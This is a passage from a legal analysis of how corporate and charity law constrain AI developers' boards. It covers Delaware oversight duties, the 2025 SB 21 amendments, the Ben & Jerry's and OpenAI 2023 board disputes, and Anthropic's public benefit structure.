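The purpose also gives no rule for weighing faster benefits against greater risk. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the one-year delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk nearly that precisely. If one director thinks the delay would cut it by 0.001 points and another thinks 1 point, they expect that reduction to save 80,000 and 80 million lives respectively, so they could vote opposite ways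 while both being completely loyal to the purpose.

OpenAI's statements leave the same gap. Altman favored caution under uncertainty, with fewer restrictions as evidence came in. He also imagined periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience," but didn't say how much. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should maximize human empowerment and keep people in control. They gave this belief as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence can outstrip people. Both commitments may be sincere, but a board deciding whether to train a larger model next month needs to know which takes priority.

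Competition makes it easier still to justify going ahead. If a careless rival is about to release a similar model, directors can argue that humanity will be better off if their own company releases its model first. Every developer can make this argument about the others. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead is meant to prevent a race, but it applies only to a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. The Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies.

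Miller and Gold acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how to settle disputes about what a purpose means. This matters less for most charities because their purposes are narrower and their mistakes are smaller. The trustees of a literacy charity may disagree about how to teach reading, but they can try one method for a year and test the children. The directors of an AI developer may not find out for decades whether they took too much risk, and a judge reviewing their decision would know even less than they did.

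## How courts enforce vague duties

Judges can enforce a duty of loyalty without working out what the best decision was. They usually ask narrower questions, such as whether a director stood to gain from the decision or whether the board looked at the evidence first. Most lawsuits against directors never reach a trial, because the shareholder has to meet several legal requirements before a judge will examine what the board did.

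Suppose an AI developer with an ordinary Delaware charter releases a model that criminals use to shut down hundreds of hospitals. The company pays $2 billion to settle the hospitals' claims. A shareholder learns that the directors approved the release without reading the safety tests, and she wants them to reimburse the company.

### Who may sue

The hospitals and their patients may have claims against the company, but they can't sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors owed that duty to the company and its shareholders. The shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but she must have owned shares when the board approved the release and must keep them until the case ends.

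Legislatures can also require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before they sue, or let companies require one. Delaware requires one for suits to enforce the balancing duty of a PBC's directors. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has let listed companies require a stake of up to 3 percent for any derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent would be $30 billion of stock.

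### Asking the directors to sue themselves

The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder therefore has to ask the board to bring the case, or persuade the judge that asking would be futile. Most argue futility, because courts rarely overturn a board's refusal.

The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in a 2021 case about Facebook, now Meta. For each director, the judge asks whether they gained something important from the alleged wrong, whether they face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, and whether they depend on someone who gained in that way or faces such liability. The shareholder may go ahead if at least one answer is yes for at least half of the directors.

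Facebook had a plan, much like the one Meta's shareholders are fighting now, to issue non-voting stock so that Zuckerberg could give away shares without losing control. It dropped the plan in 2017, after spending more than $20 million defending it, and paid the opposing shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued to make the directors repay those costs. The fund lost because it couldn't show that half the board was unfit to decide whether to sue.

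Friendship, like money, can disqualify a director. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker that the Kruse family had run for decades. After an outbreak of food poisoning, a shareholder wanted to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The trial judge found enough doubt for only seven. The appeal depended on another director, W.J. Rankin, whom Kruse's father had hired as an assistant in 1981 and later promoted to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin.

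Rankin had recently voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive. But Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote that deciding to sue someone is a more serious step than disagreeing with them in a vote, and the court let the case continue. A judge could similarly question the independence of an AI developer's directors if they owed their careers or fortunes to its founder.

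### How closely the judge looks

If the case survives, the judge has to decide how much to defer to the board. Delaware has three standards of review.

| Standard | When it usually applies | What the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Informed directors with no personal stake made the decision in good faith | Could a rational person have thought this would help the company? |
| Enhanced scrutiny | The board is resisting a takeover or selling control of the company | Did the directors have a proper reason, and did they act reasonably? |
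| Entire fairness | A controlling shareholder or most of the board had a conflict of interest | Were both the negotiations and the price fair? |

The *eBay* case against craigslist's owners shows how much the choice of standard matters, because the judge used all three. He canceled the poison pill under enhanced scrutiny and the share issue under entire fairness, but let the election schedule stand under the business judgment rule.

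An AI developer might agree to buy $10 billion of chips. If the directors have no connection to the supplier, a judge won't ask whether they could have paid $9 billion. If the developer's controlling shareholder also owns the supplier, the judge may examine who negotiated the deal and what other buyers paid, and the defendants will normally have to prove that the deal was fair.

Directors can even remove a successful chief executive under these standards. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 case about the parent company of the Market Basket supermarkets, the chief executive argued that three directors had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters. He proved that he was good at running the business and that no problem with it had prompted the directors to act, but he lost. Using one adverb for each of the three standards, the judge found that the directors had "rationally concluded—one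 could say reasonably or fairly concluded" that his resistance to oversight threatened the company.

### Why judges avoid the merits

In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share. The stock had been trading at about $38. They made the decision in a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or asking for a study of what the company was worth. Five years later the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, though it did not find that the price was too low.

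Disney paid its president, Michael Ovitz, about $130 million when he left after fourteen months, and shareholders sued the directors. The judge criticized how the board had handled his hiring but ruled for the directors because they had been neither grossly negligent nor dishonest.

Judges have several reasons for this restraint. They see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before, and they know less about the business than the directors do. They also worry that liability would make directors too cautious. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a project with an even chance of bringing in $30 million or nothing. Shareholders should want the project, since it earns $5 million on average. But directors would turn it down if they had to repay any loss themselves and would get little of any gain.

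A conflict of interest is easier to judge. A court needs no expertise in chips or AI models to see that a director owned half of the supplier, and emails often show who pushed for the deal.

The argument about timidity is much weaker when a company's failures hurt outsiders. Investors can protect themselves from a bad gamble by owning shares in many companies, while a patient in one of the hospitals has no similar protection. The argument about expertise still applies. A judge who thought the board had been too reckless with a model would have to estimate the risk herself, probably after hearing paid experts disagree.

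Careful preparation can therefore protect a reckless decision. If a board spends a whole day on alarming test results and then honestly decides that the company should release the model anyway, it has a good defense.

### When directors have to pay

Trans Union's directors settled for about $23.5 million, which was more than their insurance covered. Other directors were alarmed, and in 1986 Delaware passed section 102(b)(7), which allows the charter waivers that most large companies now have. A waiver blocks damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, and a judge can still order directors to stop an action. Since 2022, charters can protect senior officers too, but not in derivative suits.

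Because of the waiver, the directors in the hospital example owe no damages even if the shareholder proves that they were grossly negligent in not reading the safety tests. They therefore don't face a substantial likelihood of liability, so she probably can't show that asking them to sue would be futile. To get any further, she needs evidence of bad faith.

### The duty to watch for danger

One way for her to prove it is through the oversight duty, which lawyers also call the Caremark duty. Caremark was a health care company that paid doctors who sent it patients, and some of the payments were illegal. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 1995 and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the crimes.

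The parties agreed on a settlement in which the company improved its compliance procedures and the directors paid nothing. Chancellor William Allen approved it in 1996 because he thought the shareholders had a very weak case. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal problems reaches them. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so.

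*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) involved AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case because the board had set up a compliance program and received regular reports on it. The court also ruled that a director who makes no good-faith effort at oversight is disloyal, not just careless, so a charter waiver offers no protection.

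After *Stone*, a shareholder can win by showing that the directors set up no reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Blue Bell's directors were sued for having no system. Between 2009 and 2014, inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, a spider near the ingredients and many other problems at the company's plants. Tests found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about this, but according to the minutes, they told the board only that a sanitation audit had gone well.

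Blue Bell's board first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the company began a limited recall, and left the response to management. By late April the company had recalled all its products. Three people died. Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to raise money on terms that hurt existing shareholders.

The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals, paid for audits and submitted to government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine replied that all of this was management's work. The board itself had no safety committee, no regular discussion of safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. He wrote that if discussing operations in general were enough, the duty would be a "chimera," since managers mention operations at every board meeting. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and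 the parties later settled for $60 million.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 Max airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed in September 2021. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which one of the lead plaintiffs called the largest settlement of an oversight case in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021).

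The directors' insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own lawsuits. The settlement recovered only about 1 percent of the roughly $20 billion that the crashes cost the company. Its reforms may have been more useful than the money. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*, they included a way for employees to raise concerns and a new director with aviation or safety experience.

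In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held for the first time that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, as Millard, Frank and colleagues explain in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*. Officers must try to get the information they need for their jobs and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's head of security who hid evidence that someone had stolen a model could be personally liable.

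The McDonald's shareholders still lost when the judge dismissed the whole case in March. The court found that the directors had responded to the harassment and so had not acted in bad faith. Since they had no reason to fear liability, they could decide for themselves whether the company should sue Fairhurst (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). Enforcement of an officer's oversight duty therefore depends heavily on whether the board is willing to sue.

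### Which risks are mission critical

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company sold almost nothing but ice cream. Judges expect directors to pay the most attention to risks that could destroy the business. Unsafe models are an obvious candidate for such a risk at a frontier AI developer, especially one that has warned investors about existential risk.

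Most oversight claims fail because, as Strine explained, the shareholders usually have to admit that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. General Motors' directors won a case over deaths from faulty ignition switches because they had a system for reporting risks, even if a better one might have caught the problem. An AI developer's board could probably protect itself with a safety committee that met every quarter, even if the committee achieved little.

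Judges are also reluctant to use the duty against dangers that no law addresses. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in a product used by thousands of companies and government agencies. Its board had received no report on cybersecurity from its committees for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' case in 2022. The judge thought the directors' oversight had been poor, but they had assigned the subject to committees, and the company had broken no cybersecurity law.

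This is a serious obstacle for the shareholder in the hospital example. If no statute required safety tests, she would have to persuade a judge to extend the duty to an ordinary business risk. A statute that did require them would make her case much easier.

### Breaking the law for profit

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had a long record of safety violations. Shareholders sued its directors and asked the Court of Chancery to halt Massey's sale to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources.

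Strine, then a judge on that court, thought the shareholders had a plausible case. He relied on the rule that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, writing in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers."

The rule can produce odd results, since directors may lawfully take an enormous risk that no statute forbids but may not knowingly break a minor record-keeping requirement. It covers only knowing violations, so directors who honestly misread an unclear law have not acted in bad faith. Still, once legislators write a safety measure into law, a board can no longer weigh it against revenue.

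The Massey shareholders gained little from the principle. Strine refused to stop the sale, partly because he thought their claims were worth far less than the price Alpha was paying. In 2017 the court dismissed their case because they no longer owned Massey stock after the sale.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, a law that made it harder to challenge conflicts of interest and to obtain company records. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says many people saw it as an attempt to keep companies thinking of leaving the state.

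One target of SB 21 was a 2024 decision about Match Group, the owner of Tinder. Under that decision, a controlling shareholder who did a deal with the company could avoid entire fairness review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved the deal. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), the decision worried companies because it widened that review. Under SB 21, either approval is enough for most deals, but a controlling shareholder who wants to buy out all the others still needs both to avoid that review.

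If a deal qualifies, shareholders can't get damages or have a judge cancel it, so the protection is broader than a charter waiver. Meta's plan for non-voting stock may qualify, because a committee of independent directors recommended it. The shareholders suing Zuckerberg would then have to show that the committee was poorly informed or not really independent.

A shareholder of Clearway Energy argued that the new law violated Delaware's constitution. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the legislature could limit the Court of Chancery's remedies in this way, and could apply the limits to deals made before the law passed.

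The two questions before the court, set out in Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, concerned conflicts of interest, not the new limits on shareholders' access to company records. Those limits may matter more for safety. Shareholders can inspect some of a company's records before they sue, and they often need those records to show what the board knew. According to K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022), this right played an important part in the Boeing case, in which the company handed over more than 630,000 pages.

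SB 21 mostly restricts shareholders to formal documents, such as minutes, papers prepared for the board and annual accounts. They can rarely get emails unless the company failed to keep proper minutes or they can prove a compelling need. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes this as a limit on "vexatious" demands, and searching emails is expensive. The Blue Bell shareholder could probably still bring his case, since he relied on minutes that never mentioned listeria. It would be much harder to show that an AI developer's directors had read private messages warning them about a dangerous model and ignored them.

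### Charities and the attorney general

The state attorney general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, and the charity's other directors can often sue as well. To sue, anyone else generally needs a "special interest" in the charity, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the public.

Courts don't often let donors or beneficiaries sue over how a charity is run. A foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut money for nursing scholarships, and the university later closed its nursing school. In 1997 the state's highest court ruled that the foundation couldn't sue over how the university was using the money, because it hadn't reserved that right when it made the gift. But in 1990 the highest court in the District of Columbia let a group of elderly women sue the trustees of a home for poor widows in Georgetown. The trustees were planning to close the home, and the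 women belonged to the small, clearly defined group it existed to serve.

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit everyone, so almost nobody can claim to belong to a small group of beneficiaries. The wider a charity's purpose, the more enforcement depends on public officials. Tallarita, writing about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes those officials as "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. He thinks AI developers should give outsiders the power to enforce the developers' missions and a strong incentive to use it.

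Tallarita admits this may be impossible to design. A contract could forbid specific acts, such as giving executives stock options, but it couldn't tell a board when to fire the chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue. The board would have to keep discretion over those decisions, and an outside enforcer would face the same difficulties as a shareholder in Delaware.

### Climate change and Shell's directors

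In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the English High Court to review that kind of decision directly. It sought permission to sue Shell's eleven directors on the company's behalf, arguing that their plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050 was so inadequate that it breached their duties of care and loyalty under the Companies Act.

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower accepted, as Shell broadly did, that climate change posed serious risks to the company, but he refused ClientEarth permission to continue its claim against the directors. The Companies Act requires directors to consider the environment, and he held that they decide how much weight to give it. An honest decision doesn't breach the duty to promote the company's success just because it is unreasonable. To prove a breach of the duty of care, ClientEarth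 had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's plan. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who said he was not an expert in climate science or oil prices. ClientEarth also hadn't explained how the directors went wrong in balancing climate risk against other considerations.

The charity wanted the judge to order Shell to adopt a strategy for managing climate risk that complied with its directors' duties. Trower thought this was too vague to enforce, because the court would have to keep settling arguments about whether Shell was obeying. A request that an AI developer "manage catastrophic risk" would fail for the same reason. A request that it finish a particular test before releasing a particular model would be precise, but a judge would probably still leave the choice to the board.

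Trower also inferred from ClientEarth's tiny stake that the charity wanted to advance its own policies rather than the interests of Shell's shareholders as a whole. That seems a fair reading of its motives. But people who care mainly about the public can sue only as shareholders, and a judge may hold it against them that they aren't thinking like shareholders. Investors with larger stakes had little wish to sue. The shareholders who backed the claim held about 0.17 percent of the company, while 80 percent of the votes cast in 2022 had supported the board's progress on its climate plan.

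Environmental groups had more success in the Netherlands, where they sued Shell itself instead of its directors. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its net emissions, including those from the products it sold, by 45 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. An appeal court set that figure aside in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The Dutch groups didn't have to prove that cutting emissions would benefit Shell's shareholders.

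Trower said shareholders who wanted to criticize the directors should do so by voting at a general meeting. That is reasonable advice at Shell, where enough unhappy shareholders could replace the board, but of little use at a company whose founder controls the vote.

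## What happened when directors put a mission ahead of investors

Directors can have the legal right to put a mission ahead of profit and still lose to the people who supply the company's money and labor. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, lost such a dispute with their parent company, Unilever, in 2022. OpenAI's board lost one with its own staff and investors in November 2023.

Fried and Reiter call such directors "mission guardians," meaning people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors to protect a company's mission. They know of only three companies whose guardians had a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests. One of them is Anthropic, where a large enough majority of investors can end the arrangement.

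### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978, and it became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and Unilever bought it the next year. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board on which it could fill only two of the eleven seats. The other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group.

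The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and let it block uses of the brand that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. Vermont law required the directors to act in what they reasonably believed were the best interests of the corporation, which gave them wide latitude to pursue the mission.

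The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont.

The public fight was about Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license at the end of 2022, because it considered selling in the occupied territories inconsistent with its values. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," and the board publicly objected to that promise. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids companies that sell in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel.

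Fried and Reiter doubt that the decision was part of the mission. The company had historically prioritized causes such as sustainability and philanthropy, and its articles of incorporation call the mission "nonpartisan." But the same passage of the articles mentions eliminating injustices in "international communities," so the directors had some basis for claiming that it was. Vague purposes allow this kind of dispute, and here nobody had clear authority to settle it.

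Pension funds in several American states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion under state laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board.

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The pension funds sold less than 1 percent of the company, which was worth about $150 billion. The decision almost certainly cost Unilever's investors something, but neither loss figure separates its effect from that of the disappointing results Unilever published at about the time of the announcement.

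In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. His previous license could expire, but the new rights let him sell it indefinitely. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. That is right if the directors only wanted to stop the sales. If they also wanted to end their company's part in those sales, they partly succeeded, since Zinger no longer needs a license from Ben & Jerry's and didn't get the English-language trademarks. The directors also won some concessions from Unilever, which agreed in a later settlement to pay $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups. Unilever then promised Palestinian almond farmers $2 million a year for at least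 ten years. The two sides were soon back in court over these payments.

The directors then lost their seats. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), that left two directors, both with links to Magnum and Unilever.

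In August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the latest lawsuit by Ben & Jerry's independent directors. He found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new rules on who may serve (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). The 2000 agreement made these directors responsible for the company's mission but, as Castel read it, didn't let them sue on the company's behalf to protect that mission.

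Five days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper, but a company spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much more legal power. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff and business into a for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, and the nonprofit's directors kept full control. Investors agreed to a cap on their profits of up to one hundred times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

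The company told investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that its mission took precedence over profit. Fried and Reiter think the directors' only obligation was to that mission. The directors also seem to have owned little or no company stock.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chair. Microsoft, which had by then committed up to $13 billion, got a few minutes' notice.

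Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." The director was probably right about the law, since a charity for safe AI could in principle serve its purpose by closing a dangerous project.

Destroying OpenAI made much less sense as a plan, because it could serve the mission only if the work stopped, and the board had no means of stopping it. On November 20 about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman. If they had all left, they would probably have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders.

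The employees also had money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

By November 22 the board had given in and reinstated Altman. D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to keep a seat. Sutskever and Murati later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter regard both as among OpenAI's more safety-minded leaders and think the company may have become less safe as a result. They say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened these departures, and both might have left anyway.

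### Why the directors fired Altman

The directors may have fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. An independent review reached that conclusion, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Several witnesses also talked about trust at the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying," RTÉ reported. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found against Musk, but his case was about OpenAI's turn toward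 profit, so the verdict didn't settle why the board had acted.

A board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports will struggle to judge whether a model is safe. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

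If the firing was mainly about honesty, though, an ordinary company's board might have done the same, and the episode is weaker evidence about mission guardians. Fried and Reiter reply that the damage was the same whatever the motive, and they doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused it. Such directors do fire chief executives, but they would probably have consulted an investor as important as Microsoft first.

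### Whether such boards do too little or too much

Many scholars worry that boards with a social mission will end up putting profit first. The economists Hart and Zingales, who argued that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, call this "amoral drift." Suppose a company has a million small shareholders, and a bidder who plans to make it pollute offers $12 for shares worth $10. A shareholder who hates pollution knows her decision is very unlikely to affect the outcome, so she may as well sell and take the extra $2. If most shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. Directors who expect such a bid may make the company pollute before it arrives, to keep their jobs.

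OpenAI had no scattered shareholders of this kind. The Harvard chapter blames OpenAI's drift on its "superstakeholders," the employees and Microsoft. In ProMarket (2024), Tallarita adds that AI developers need enormous sums, which investors are unlikely to provide without some control in return. In a passage that Board Agenda quotes, he concludes that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives."

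Fried and Reiter accept that mission guardians may do too little but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody, they may start fights that harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

These two explanations of what happened at OpenAI are compatible. The board had the legal power to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. The proposed remedies are harder to reconcile. Fried and Reiter favor letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, though they admit that this makes guardians more likely to do too little.

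Neither theory has much evidence. Even if only half of all companies with guardians ever had a crisis like these, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both had one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have few cases, and say that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely.

Failures are also easier to see than successes. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before it broke down in public. If the board did save the Waterbury plant, it did so in private, and Fried and Reiter's source for the story is a complaint the board filed in court 14 years later. A board that quietly talked an AI developer into delaying a model might leave no public trace. This makes it hard to tell how often guardians do too much or how often they give in.

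### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Some successful companies are controlled by organizations that investors can't remove. A charitable trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker, and uses its income from the company to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and pays for medical research and humanitarian work.

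Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors, because both missions depend on profit. When Hershey makes more money from chocolate, there is more for the school. But if OpenAI could earn billions from a dangerous model, its mission would require it to give up the money. Hershey's directors also owe the usual Delaware duties to shareholders. The clothing company Patagonia is also controlled by a trust, but it has no outside investors who could lose money because of it.

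The danger seems to come from combining freedom from investors' control with a mission that can cost investors a lot of money. Hershey and Novo Nordisk suggest that the freedom alone doesn't produce a crisis. An AI developer could avoid the conflict by adopting a mission that never required it to give up profit, but such a mission would do little for the public beyond what an ordinary profit-seeking board would do.

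### Legal duties and practical power

No judge decided the outcome of either dispute. OpenAI's investors couldn't remove the directors, who could legally have stayed and refused to take Altman back. The directors gave in because control of the company would have been worth very little without its staff. Unilever won because it controlled the business and could transfer the brand rights. Zinger had held those rights for four years by the time Castel ruled.

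Because OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to the mission, they could fire Altman without worrying much about a lawsuit from investors, and they held out for several days against intense pressure. But this duty bound only the directors, so it gave employees and Microsoft no reason to accept the decision.

A board might do better with a smaller decision. Hundreds of people threatened to quit when the removal of the chief executive put the value of their shares in doubt. Far fewer would probably quit over a three-month delay for safety tests. Even then, as Fried and Reiter point out, companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up, and dissatisfied researchers can join them. A legal requirement that applied to every developer would weaken the threat to leave, because researchers couldn't avoid the tests by changing employers.

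## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Since 2013 Delaware has offered companies with a mission a legal form called the public benefit corporation, which both Anthropic and OpenAI now use. The form protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake, but it doesn't let the public make them do so. Anthropic therefore added a trust that elects most of its directors, on the theory that directors pay attention to whoever can replace them. However, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, the same number the founders control.

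### The duty to balance

Section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. Section 365(a) places this duty on the board.

The law doesn't specify how much weight the board must give each interest, though. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion can spend $30 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. A PBC's board can spend the money and openly say that it is doing so to protect other people, but it can also weigh everyone's interests and decide that $30 billion is too much.

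A PBC's directors should also have more freedom when somebody wants to buy the company. If a rival with a poor safety record offered twice the market price, they could refuse because the rival was dangerous, without having to argue that the shares were worth even more. Gadinis, the Berkeley professor, told Ortutay that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid the position Twitter's directors were in when the company was sold to Musk.

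Under Section 365(b), however, directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is harmed by what the company does. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the board should have weighed the interests of the people who caught the disease, but those people couldn't sue the directors for failing to do so.

The same section protects directors from their shareholders. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This standard is very close to the business judgment rule. A judge would ask whether the directors had read the safety tests and whether they stood to gain personally, and would leave the balancing to them.

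Since 2020, under section 365(c), owning shares in the company doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest for directors, though most own shares and might seem to have a personal stake in choosing profit. Directors without a conflict also don't act disloyally or in bad faith by failing to balance the required interests, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The usual charter waiver therefore protects them from paying damages.

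Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, how it measures progress and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the report or have anyone outside check it.

Anthropic does more than this by publishing its report, which it plans to do every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, one of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved," and closes with comments from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, says that people used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and that clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. But customers will pay for work like this,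 so it doesn't show what the board does when the public's interests and the company's profits conflict.

### Who can sue, and for what

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires those who sue to hold at least 2 percent of the shares between them on the day they file. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, even if that is less than 2 percent.

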